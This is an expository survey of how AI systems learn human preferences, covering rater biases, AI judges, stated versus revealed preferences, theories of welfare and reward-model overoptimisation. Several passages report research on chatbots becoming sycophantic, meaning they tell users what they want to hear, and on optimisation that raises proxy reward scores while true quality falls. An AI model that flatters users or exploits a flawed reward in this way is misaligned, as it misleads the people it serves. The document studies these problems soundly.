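Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated raters modelled on real people, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. Its results differed from the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights fell from 63° with the standard method to 41°, which is still a large error.

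Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility, so any method for finding it needs an assumption or more information. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps. Even two comparisons per person give some indication of how much people differ, and they use this to partly correct DPO.

### What raters reward besides quality

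So far, the raters have known which answer they preferred. Real raters also take shortcuts, and the reward model treats these as preferences.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work from 2024 showing that longer answers are over-represented among chosen answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds that chosen answers are longer on average, but calls the effect modest.

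Raters can be right to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 test of two corrections that made scores less dependent on length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where raters favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, and some models trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers overcorrected, preferring short wrong answers to correct ones.

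An answer's style matters too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers altered answers, for example by adding jargon or making them vaguer, and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The reward models came closest to human judgement on structured formatting, but favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Jargon can make an answer sound confident and expert, but an answer can be confident without it, so this is only indirect evidence about confidence. *Preference learning in shades of gray* also found slightly more joy and love in the tone of chosen answers and slightly more anger in rejected ones.

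### Do raters want to hear that they are right?

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Many people concluded that human raters teach chatbots to flatter.

More recent evidence suggests a weaker and less consistent effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, paid raters judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of a website voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment has raters in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test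 set of 299 answers, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority in 92% of cases.

The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
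| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so the second row isn't evidence of flattery. The last row is more worrying, but only for Chatbot Arena. In all three data sets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

A small imbalance in the comparisons can still affect the reward score. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. A reward model given only which answer was more agreeable would score that answer higher by ln(35.5 / 24.9), or about 0.35. Because the model would learn this preference from valid and invalid claims together, it might reward agreement with both.

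*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests two reasons why raters may prefer answers that agree with the user. They may share the user's belief, or they may find agreement more supportive even if they don't. If they prefer agreement because they share the belief, the effect should be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral claims fits that prediction. But the site usually compares answers from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

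Removing the tilt towards agreement might not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became more sycophantic after training on comparisons in which the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% versus 6.41%). Checking only whether raters favoured agreement would not have revealed a problem with that data.

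### Scores and comparisons from the same lawyers

Developers can also ask for ratings. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons from one group of experienced lawyers on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for jurors. A rubric is a list of criteria that earn or lose points.

For each task, the researchers varied a language model's instructions so that it wrote answers at three levels of quality. They then checked whether each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbours swap places and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

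Single judgements were much less reliable. Individual comparisons favoured the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2%. The comparisons did well overall because their random errors largely cancelled out.

The two methods therefore rank the same answers differently, much as people in the gambling experiments chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. It is less certain which ranking is better, because the standard was the quality the researchers had tried to create, and a lawyer comparing two documents might notice polish more easily than a missing clause. A rubric can catch the missing clause, but only if its author thought to list it. For this data at least, a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the intended order much more reliably than one trained on rubric scores.

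### Judging what happened or how well it was done

It's fairly clear what a rater is judging when they compare two short answers, but less clear when they compare two sequences of actions, such as two attempts by an AI agent to book a trip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

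Imagine a vehicle that starts five moves from the goal. A rater sees two clips of three moves each.

| | Clip 1: away from the goal, two coins | Clip 2: towards the goal, no coins |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | −1 + 50 − 8 = 41 | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 |

Under the partial-return model, raters compare the points earned during the clips, so they would favour clip 1. Under the regret model, they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Clip 1 has a regret of 4 and clip 2 has none, so they would favour clip 2.

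If a rater picks clip 2 because it shows better driving, an algorithm that assumes partial return will treat the choice as a preference for three moves without coins over three moves with them. It might therefore give coins a negative reward.

Partial return is the more common assumption, but people in this game naturally judged more by regret. Most chatbot training treats each answer as a single step, so the distinction matters little there, but it is important for agents that carry out long tasks.

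### Changing the raters to fit the model

When a model of human choice is wrong, researchers usually try to improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer. Because they taught every participant the game's scoring system, they knew the true rewards. They tested three interventions.

The first showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, which developers couldn't do in practice because they would need to know the reward already. The second trained people to calculate one of these two figures and use it to choose. The third only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

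The table shows how often people picked the clip that the target model ranked higher.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
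| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the figure and training people to use partial return both had large effects. Training people to use regret helped less, partly because they were already closer to it, and the effect disappeared in the new game. People trained to use regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained to use partial return, which suggests that calculating regret had tired them. Rewording the question worked only for partial return. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, no rewording significantly improved the fit to the model it targeted.

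The groups were very small in every intervention except the first. The statistical tests also probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treated each choice as a separate observation even though the roughly 500 choices in each training group came from ten people.

### Better measurement or trained answers?

If people choose by a rule that researchers have just taught them, better agreement with it isn't evidence that we know more about their values. A more relevant test is whether the learned reward is closer to the true one. In the game it often was, since algorithms that learned from the influenced choices more often found a reward that led to near-perfect play. But training people in partial return failed this test in the original game, even though their choices fitted the model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of clips that showed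 the value of finishing.

The game had a true reward because the researchers had told people what everything was worth. Real raters bring their own values, and a rule for choosing between clips can override those values. The researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return, so people taught the partial return rule were often choosing a clip they didn't think was better.

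If an agent guesses a traveller's dates correctly by luck, a rater who judges immediate outcomes will approve, but one who judges decision-making won't. Telling raters which to judge makes their answers easier to interpret, much as explaining a scale does. But someone first has to decide whether lucky guesses deserve a reward, a question about values that training the raters can't settle.

Training raters is therefore easiest to defend when they accept the rule as a fair description of what they meant. Untrained people's judgments were already closer to regret than to partial return, so developers could often gain more by switching their algorithm to regret than by teaching people partial return. But regret is harder to compute, because the algorithm has to find the best possible play for every candidate reward.

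Raters may also adjust their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were teaching an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil in it the norms they thought it should have. Those answers may be closer to people's considered values than their ordinary choices are, but they aren't the noisy choices that the reward model assumes.

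### Labels from an AI judge

Many developers now use a language model to make some or all of the comparisons, which mainly saves money and time. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' work at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement, while a language model can produce many labels at little extra cost.

AI judges also have biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found that they prefer longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and answers from models similar to themselves. These biases can pass to a chatbot trained on the judges' labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on labels from GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from a simple rule based on model size, and the paper considers length bias in the GPT-4o labels a likely reason.

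The judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained small models using scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

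To correct such biases, Xia and colleagues have people label some of the pairs that the AI judge has labelled. Suppose the judge prefers a new chatbot's answers to the old one's in 70% of a large set of comparisons. On a smaller set with both kinds of label, the judge prefers the new chatbot 72% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The estimated bias is 12 points, so the corrected figure is

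70 − (72 − 60) = 58%.

If the smaller set contains different kinds of answers, the method gives more weight to the kinds that are common in the larger set. A second version applies the same subtraction to DPO's training penalty.

This takes fewer human labels when the judge agrees with people more often. In the error bound for the DPO version, the part that depends on human labels is proportional to √(ν / n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of pairs with both labels. With 10% disagreement, 1,000 such pairs make that part of the bound as small as 10,000 would if the judge were no help.

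In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a data set at random to imitate a bad AI judge, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat a comparison answer.

| Training data | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, no correction | 83.9% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected | 93.3% | 78.8% | 67.1% |
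| All original labels | 96.1% | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the lost performance, but random flips are an easy kind of error to correct. They turn an 80% majority into a 56% majority without changing which answer wins, whereas a judge that favours long answers can reverse the result. Xia and colleagues also tested a real AI judge that agreed only 62% of the time with the reference labels, which came from a stronger language model rather than from people. The corrected model won 79.1% of its dialogue comparisons, compared with 72.3% without correction and 83.7% with all the reference labels.

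Even a perfect correction would only make the AI judge's labels match the human ones. If people picked an answer because it was longer or because it agreed with them, the corrected labels would favour it too.

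## What people say, what they do and what they endorse

People who label chatbot answers state preferences, often about answers they have no use for. An AI system could learn instead from what people do when the result affects them. But the two kinds of data can conflict, as when a traveller says that comfort matters most and then books the cheapest tickets. A system that books her next flight needs a way to choose which data to rely on.

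### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of data using real money. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, either a person's earlier choices or a prompt the person had written, and had it predict what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. The participants also chose from these pairs, without knowing that the researchers would score the AI's predictions against their choices. A random draw decided whether one of their own picks or one of the AI's set their bonus, so they had good reason to choose carefully and write a useful prompt.

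Some pairs were easy because one lottery was clearly better, and some were hard because the two were close. The rest were meant to bring out inconsistencies like the ones Allais described. The table shows how many of the later picks the AI predicted correctly.

| What the AI had | All pairs | Easy | Hard | Allais-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's 13 choices | 74% | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| The person's prompt | 71% | 95% | 66% | 66% |

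The choices' advantage of three percentage points is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person was 65% accurate, so the choices improved accuracy by nine points and the prompts by six. Two choices from the hard or Allais-type pairs were enough to match the prompts. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

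The prompts were short, averaging 239 characters. Claude used 1,546 characters to describe each person from their choices, and an agent with that description predicted 73% of the later picks. So most of what the choices reveal can be put into words, but people often don't manage it, and neither do some AI systems. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, an agent with its description predicted 71% of the later picks, no better than with people's own prompts.

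Participants also picked which of the two agents should decide for them. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people picked the agent that did better for them, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. This is only weak evidence that people can't tell which agent would do better for them. With about 195 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%. An agent could also come out ahead by a single question, which might be luck.

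### Later choices as the standard

Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose. If people make the same mistakes in both rounds, this scoring rewards an agent for learning the mistakes.

Suppose a woman writes a prompt telling the agent to always take the lottery with the higher average payment, and she stands by this on reflection. But when she sees actual lotteries, the chance of winning nothing frightens her, and she breaks her rule by taking the safer option in four of 13 pairs. She makes the same choices in the second round. An agent given her prompt will match nine of her 13 second-round choices, or 69%, while an agent that has learned about her fear could match all 13. If she regards the four safe choices as lapses, the agent with the prompt did what she wanted every time.

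In the experiment, the agent with the choices had the biggest advantage over the agent with the prompt for people who showed the most Allais-type inconsistencies. Each inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices, and the agents did not differ significantly for people who showed none. Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. We would see the same pattern if the inconsistencies were mistakes and the agent with the choices had learned to copy them.

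Mistaken choices probably don't explain the whole gap, because the prompts also did worse on the easy pairs, where few people would dispute which lottery is better. Some prompts evidently misled the agent about things their writers understood.

People choosing between lotteries also face little temptation and have little reason to worry about looking good. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when those influences make people's statements differ from their choices, their true preferences may be unclear, which makes it harder to judge an agent.

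### A guest who empties the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will put it out of her reach. They argue that a social media platform can make the host's mistake even if its only goal is for its users to be happy.

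In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a planning side. After each post, there is a probability p that the post has gripped the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the planning side decides whether to stay. There is also a probability q after each post that the planning side still wants more. A post is worth v while it does and nothing afterwards, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, then on average

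posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers those viewed on impulse afterward. Here are some results with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
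| Much more gripping | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Users view ten posts per visit in both of the last two rows, but they gain nothing in one and 10 in the other. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell which kind of content it has. As it makes the posts more gripping, its data show only rising interest until the posts become more gripping than in the third row. The user's planning side then expects a loss from each visit, and the user quits altogether.

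In this model, more gripping content can raise utility for a while before lowering it, if the more gripping posts are also worth more to the planning side.

The model shows that behaviour can mislead in this way, but contains no data on how often it does. Some behaviour is still informative in the model, because the planning side controls the decision to visit. Someone who scrolls for three hours on Sunday afternoon and deletes the app that evening has revealed a preference both times, but in the model the deletion is the better guide to their utility. Kleinberg and his co-authors get this result by treating the planning side's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, an assumption that other researchers dispute.

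### Tweets people read and tweets they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users of Twitter, now called X, what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed.

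Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it and answered questions about its politics and emotions. Comparing the two sets helps separate the algorithm's effect from the person's decisions, since someone who sees a lot of angry tweets may simply follow angry people.

The table shows the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the latest tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the latest tweets varied.

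| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets first. When asked, though, people only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets slightly less. People's behaviour and their stated preferences therefore don't conflict much for most of what they read, and the clearest conflict is over politics.

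Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets by keeping the ten each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also had fewer tweets from the other side.

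Answers about individual tweets may therefore be a poor guide to considered values as well. A reader might believe she ought to hear from people she disagrees with, and still say no to each of their tweets. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they enjoy a quarrel. Milli and colleagues point out that the pool of tweets was small and that the algorithm had picked about half of it, so readers may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

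### Following, liking and arguing

Some kinds of online behaviour match what people say much more closely than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They compared the values each person reported, from a standard list of 19 such as tradition and caring, with the values a language model found in posts.

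Posts from the accounts people followed had a rank correlation of 0.30 with their stated values, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The correlation was −0.15 for the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to promote. The researchers also looked at what people did with posts over the next 24 hours.

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
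| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies are rare, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. They haven't tested this directly, and the evidence on replies is thin, because only about 65 of the 961 acts of engagement, by 149 people, were replies.

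If the explanation is right, someone who argues with a cruel post is acting on her values, and the mistake is to treat her reply as a request for more cruel posts. Developers could correct it without asking her anything, by giving replies less weight or checking whether they are hostile.

### Prices people state and prices they pay

Researchers who study spending usually worry that people's statements are wrong. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had used the same method to measure both amounts. The stated amount was typically 1.35 times the real one. A few extreme results, including a ratio of 25, raised the mean ratio to 2.60.

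The ratio of stated to actual payments also rose with the stated amount. In the simplest model, people who say they would pay $10 actually pay about $10, but people who say $32.50 pay only half. Part of this pattern may be automatic, because exaggeration by a study's participants raises both the stated amount and the ratio.

The gap is smaller for consumer goods. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found an average of 21% across 77 studies. They found it was about 10 points larger when researchers inferred the price from choices between products than when they asked for it directly. Murphy's team had found that choice-based questions reduced the bias, but the results may not conflict, because Murphy's team counted simple yes-or-no questions about a price as choices, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted them as direct questions.

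How much hypothetical answers distort a utility function depends on what the function is for. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. The bias was often negligible in health research but common in research on transport and consumer goods. In many studies, people exaggerated how much they would pay in total, or how likely they were to buy anything, but traded one feature against another at about the same rate as in real choices. A traveler's survey answers might therefore correctly show how much legroom she would give up to avoid a stop, even if they overstate how likely she is to take the trip.

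People seem to exaggerate more when a choice reflects on their character. Haghani and colleagues describe two experiments in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that this might also inflate real donations when people know they are in an experiment.

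Murphy's team assumed, like most of this research, that real payments show what something is worth to people. But payments are also flawed. The business students whose offers for a keyboard followed the digits of their social security numbers were bidding real money. A man might say he would give $50 to protect a forest, then give $20 when the collector arrives. He may have exaggerated to look generous, or he may sincerely think $50 is right but have been unwilling to part with it at the time. The ratio of what he said to what he gave is 2.5 either way, but $20 is the better guide to his values only if he exaggerated.

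### Choice itself as the target

Whether statements or behaviour seem more accurate in these studies depends partly on the standard the researchers used. To say which is closer to a person's values, we need to decide what counts as their values, and economists and philosophers have proposed several answers.

The simplest view is that a person's values are whatever their choices reveal. The best argument for it is that it keeps out other people's opinions. The traveller knows things about her budget and her week that no analyst knows, and she is the one who will wait in the airport. If an analyst may overrule her bookings by claiming that she "really" wants comfort, it is hard to say what would stop him from substituting his own taste for hers.

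Critics reply that choices change with details that shouldn't matter. The man in the cafeteria takes cake when it is next to the till and fruit when it isn't, so his choices don't reveal a single ranking. A defender could say that cake by the till and cake on a far shelf are different options, and that he prefers only the first to fruit. His choices are then consistent, but they don't show what he would want in a cafeteria with a new layout. This defence also gives an AI system that controls the layout no reason to choose one arrangement over another.

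### Choice without the mistakes

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that analysts should keep choice as the standard but rank two options only when a person's choices between them are consistent. They separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the order of food on a shelf. Fruit counts as better than soup if the person never takes soup when fruit is available, whatever the circumstances. Their method doesn't rank cake against fruit if the person sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit when both are available.

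An analyst may then discard choices that other evidence shows to be mistaken. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, because that is where traffic comes from at home. Their mistake doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, if the man can't see the fruit on days when it is behind a pillar, we can ignore what he took on those days, and his remaining choices may rank fruit above cake.

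This approach has the advantage of making only modest claims that other people can check. For example, we don't need a theory of his deepest desires to find out whether he saw the fruit.

The main objection is that it gives no answer in many of the cases where people most want one. Beth orders fruit a week ahead but takes cake at the counter, and she can see both options clearly. Unless we count temptation as a mistake, we can't rank the two from her choices. A defender can reply that no ranking is better than a false one. An AI system could leave such cases to Beth, as long as she is there to ask and the decision can wait.

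### What a better-informed person would want

A more ambitious answer is that a person's values are what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. The economist John Harsanyi defended a view like this. Suppose a woman refuses amniocentesis because she thinks the risk of miscarriage is ten times higher than it is. On this view, an adviser should follow what she would choose if she knew the real risk.

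The best argument for the view is that people already treat their own preferences this way. If she learns the real figure and changes her mind, she will say that she had been misinformed, not that refusing used to be right for her. In a simple case like this, an adviser can test the idea by telling her the figure and asking again.

If the imagined person fully understood every life she might lead, her tastes could be quite different from those of the woman who asked for advice. Her conclusions might also depend on the order in which she learned things, so different orders could produce informed versions of her who disagree.

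The philosopher Peter Railton dealt with part of this problem by asking what a person's informed version would want for the actual person. An expert might love a subtle, expensive wine but would advise her uninformed self to buy the cheap one if that self couldn't taste the difference. This stops the expert's tastes from replacing the beginner's, but it doesn't settle which expert to listen to if there are several.

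### Is there a rational person inside?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural economics wrongly assumes that everyone contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that a surrounding layer of psychology distorts them. On this view, economists should remove the distortions to recover the preferences underneath. Infante and his co-authors say that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent.

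Their best argument is to imagine someone with the cafeteria customer's tastes but with perfect information, attention and self-control. Where the cake is placed might still affect his choice. Reasoning can correct a false belief about calories, but it can't determine how much he should want cake, and he might want it more when it is in front of him. If so, he has made no error, and we have no context-free preference to recover.

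The objection applies directly to the model of social media users, in which the user's planning side is an inner agent of this kind. The guest who ate the chips might think that her plans are too strict and that parties are for eating chips.

Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that we can correct a mistake without believing in an inner rational agent. We can know that the woman was wrong about the risk of miscarriage without assuming one. This is a good defence of correcting particular errors of fact, and Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't need an inner agent either. It is a weaker defence of fitting a complete utility function and calling it the person's true one, because correcting every factual error may not leave a single ranking.

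People's answers often change even when they learn nothing new, which is some reason to take that possibility seriously. Sugden proposes that we stop looking for the ranking and judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to choose for themselves.

### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most AI systems should not be aligned to preferences. They say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. If a user's preferences on Monday differ from those on Friday, it is unclear which ones a system should follow. They also doubt that one number per outcome can represent values that people refuse to trade off against each other.

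They propose that each system should follow standards suited to its role. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standards for that job. The people affected would negotiate these standards. The aim is to have many systems with different standards that people can agree on despite their different values, rather than one system that maximises everyone's combined preferences.

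The best argument for this is that we already judge human professionals this way. A good doctor gives her patient the facts, respects a refusal and won't prescribe something harmful just because he asks for it. She isn't simply trying to maximise the satisfaction of his preferences, and she can do all this without knowing his complete utility function. Her duties to him also stay the same when his mood changes.

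Defenders of preference learning argue that critics define preferences too narrowly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word for everything a person cares about, including other people's welfare and the distant future. In that sense, a patient who wants doctors to be honest has a preference for honesty, and a system that learned his preferences well would take it into account. For values that people won't trade against each other, a system can learn a range of numbers or several separate scores for each outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest such methods themselves.

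Someone still has to find out which norms people accept, by asking or observing them. People's answers about norms, like their other answers, can depend on wording and on the wish to look good. Negotiation may improve on a quick rating because people hear each other's reasons, but it is slower, and some of those affected will not take part.

Norms also leave many decisions open. A travel assistant can't work out from "act in the client's interest" whether this client would pay $200 to avoid two stops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Choosing between flights may be one such task, so the two sides could agree on much of what the assistant should do.

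They differ more over cases that the client's record doesn't cover. Suppose the cheapest ticket has a connection so short that she will probably miss it. A system trained on her bookings would buy it, while a good travel agent would warn her first. A defender of preference learning can say that she would prefer the warning too, but her bookings can't show that if no website has ever offered her one.

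## What happens when a system optimises a mismeasured utility

Suppose a travel assistant has learned a client's utility function fairly well but badly overrates a few unusual itineraries. Those errors hardly matter if an airline uses the function to summarise what she likes. But if the assistant searches thousands of itineraries for the highest score, it will tend to pick an overrated one, because the errors push those itineraries towards the top of the ranking.

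### Picking the best of 100 options

Suppose the true utilities of 100 options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One rater scores every option, and each score contains an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If a survey averages the 100 scores, the errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically wrong by only about 0.1.

A system that picks the option with the highest score will get one that scores about 3.5 on average but is truly worth about 1.8. Options reach the top partly because they are good and partly because the rater's error favoured them. Here both have the same spread, so each accounts for half of the winner's score. More generally, when both follow bell curves centred on 0,

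expected true utility = score × variance of true utility / (variance of true utility + variance of error).

Now suppose ten of the options also have a worthless feature, such as jargon, that raters overrate by 3. This raises the survey average by only 0.3. But the highest-rated of those ten scores about 5.2, compared with about 3.5 for the best of the other 90, so the system usually picks it. Its true value is about 1.1, because the system has in effect chosen from ten options instead of 100.

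Averaging the scores of 25 independent raters makes the random errors five times smaller.

| | Winner with random errors only | Best-scoring option with the overrated feature |
|---|---|---|
| One rater: score | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| One rater: true utility | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 25 raters: score | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 25 raters: true utility | 2.5 | 1.5 |

When the errors are only random, averaging the 25 raters' ratings leads to an option about as good as perfect measurement would find. But if all the raters share a mistake of 3, averaging doesn't reduce it. Averaging also makes an option with the worthless feature more certain to win, because random errors now rarely lift one of the other 90 options above it.

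A longer list of candidates also creates more chances for an error to change which one is chosen. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) used a learned simulation to choose among control policies for simulated robots. When the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32, regret rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a walking task but fell on a running task. Regret can rise even when the chosen option is better. In the example with random errors, going from 10 options to 100 raises the winner's true utility from 1.1 to 1.8, but raises the utility of the best available option by even more.

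### Chatbots that score higher and get worse

Random errors of this kind make a system's choices worse than they look, but more searching still helps. With AI chatbots, more optimisation can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers instead, and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model and checked its answers with the gold one.

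They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised chatbot's answers and the original's. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

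They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A small example shows how such answers can produce a rise and then a fall. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers perfectly, and their true utilities follow the same bell curve as before. One answer in 1,000 is truly worth −5, but the reward model scores it 10. On average, the best of 10 answers is then worth 1.5 and the best of 100 is worth 1.8, but the best of 1,000 is worth −2.0, because 1,000 answers will probably include a bad one, which the reward model will rank first.

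Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. But the experiment covers only the gap between the small reward models and their labels. If human raters overrate agreement or length, the labels are wrong too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture this.

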